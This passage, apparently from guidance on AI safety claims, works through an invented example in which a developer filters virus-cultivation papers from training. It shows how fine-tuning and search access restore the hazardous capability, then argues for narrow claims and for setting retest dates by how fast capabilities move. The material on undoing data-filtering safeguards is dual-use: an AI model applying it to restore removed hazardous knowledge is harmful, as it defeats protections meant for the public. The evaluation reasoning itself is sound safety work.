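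An adequate claim might read like this invented example. A developer removed papers on growing a certain group of viruses from all stages of training. Its model scored 27% on new questions written by outside experts. Guessing would score 25%, and an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data scored 58%. The filtered model reached 49% after $20,000 of fine-tuning on 30,000 papers, and 55% with a search engine. The developer therefore claims protection only against people who have neither the papers nor web access, and has kept its refusal training and classifiers unchanged.

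That claim is much less impressive than announcing that the model knows nothing about the viruses, but a customer can use it. The result with a search engine shows that the filter adds almost no protection when a hosted model has web access, so the developer can't justify relaxing its classifiers there.

The retest date should depend on how fast the relevant tools are changing. Kimi's reported hacking scores more than doubled in about three months, so annual tests would be too infrequent for that hazard. The developer should also retest early if someone publishes a restored copy of the model, if a new agent system makes the model noticeably more capable, or if the developer plans to change any of the safeguards on its list.
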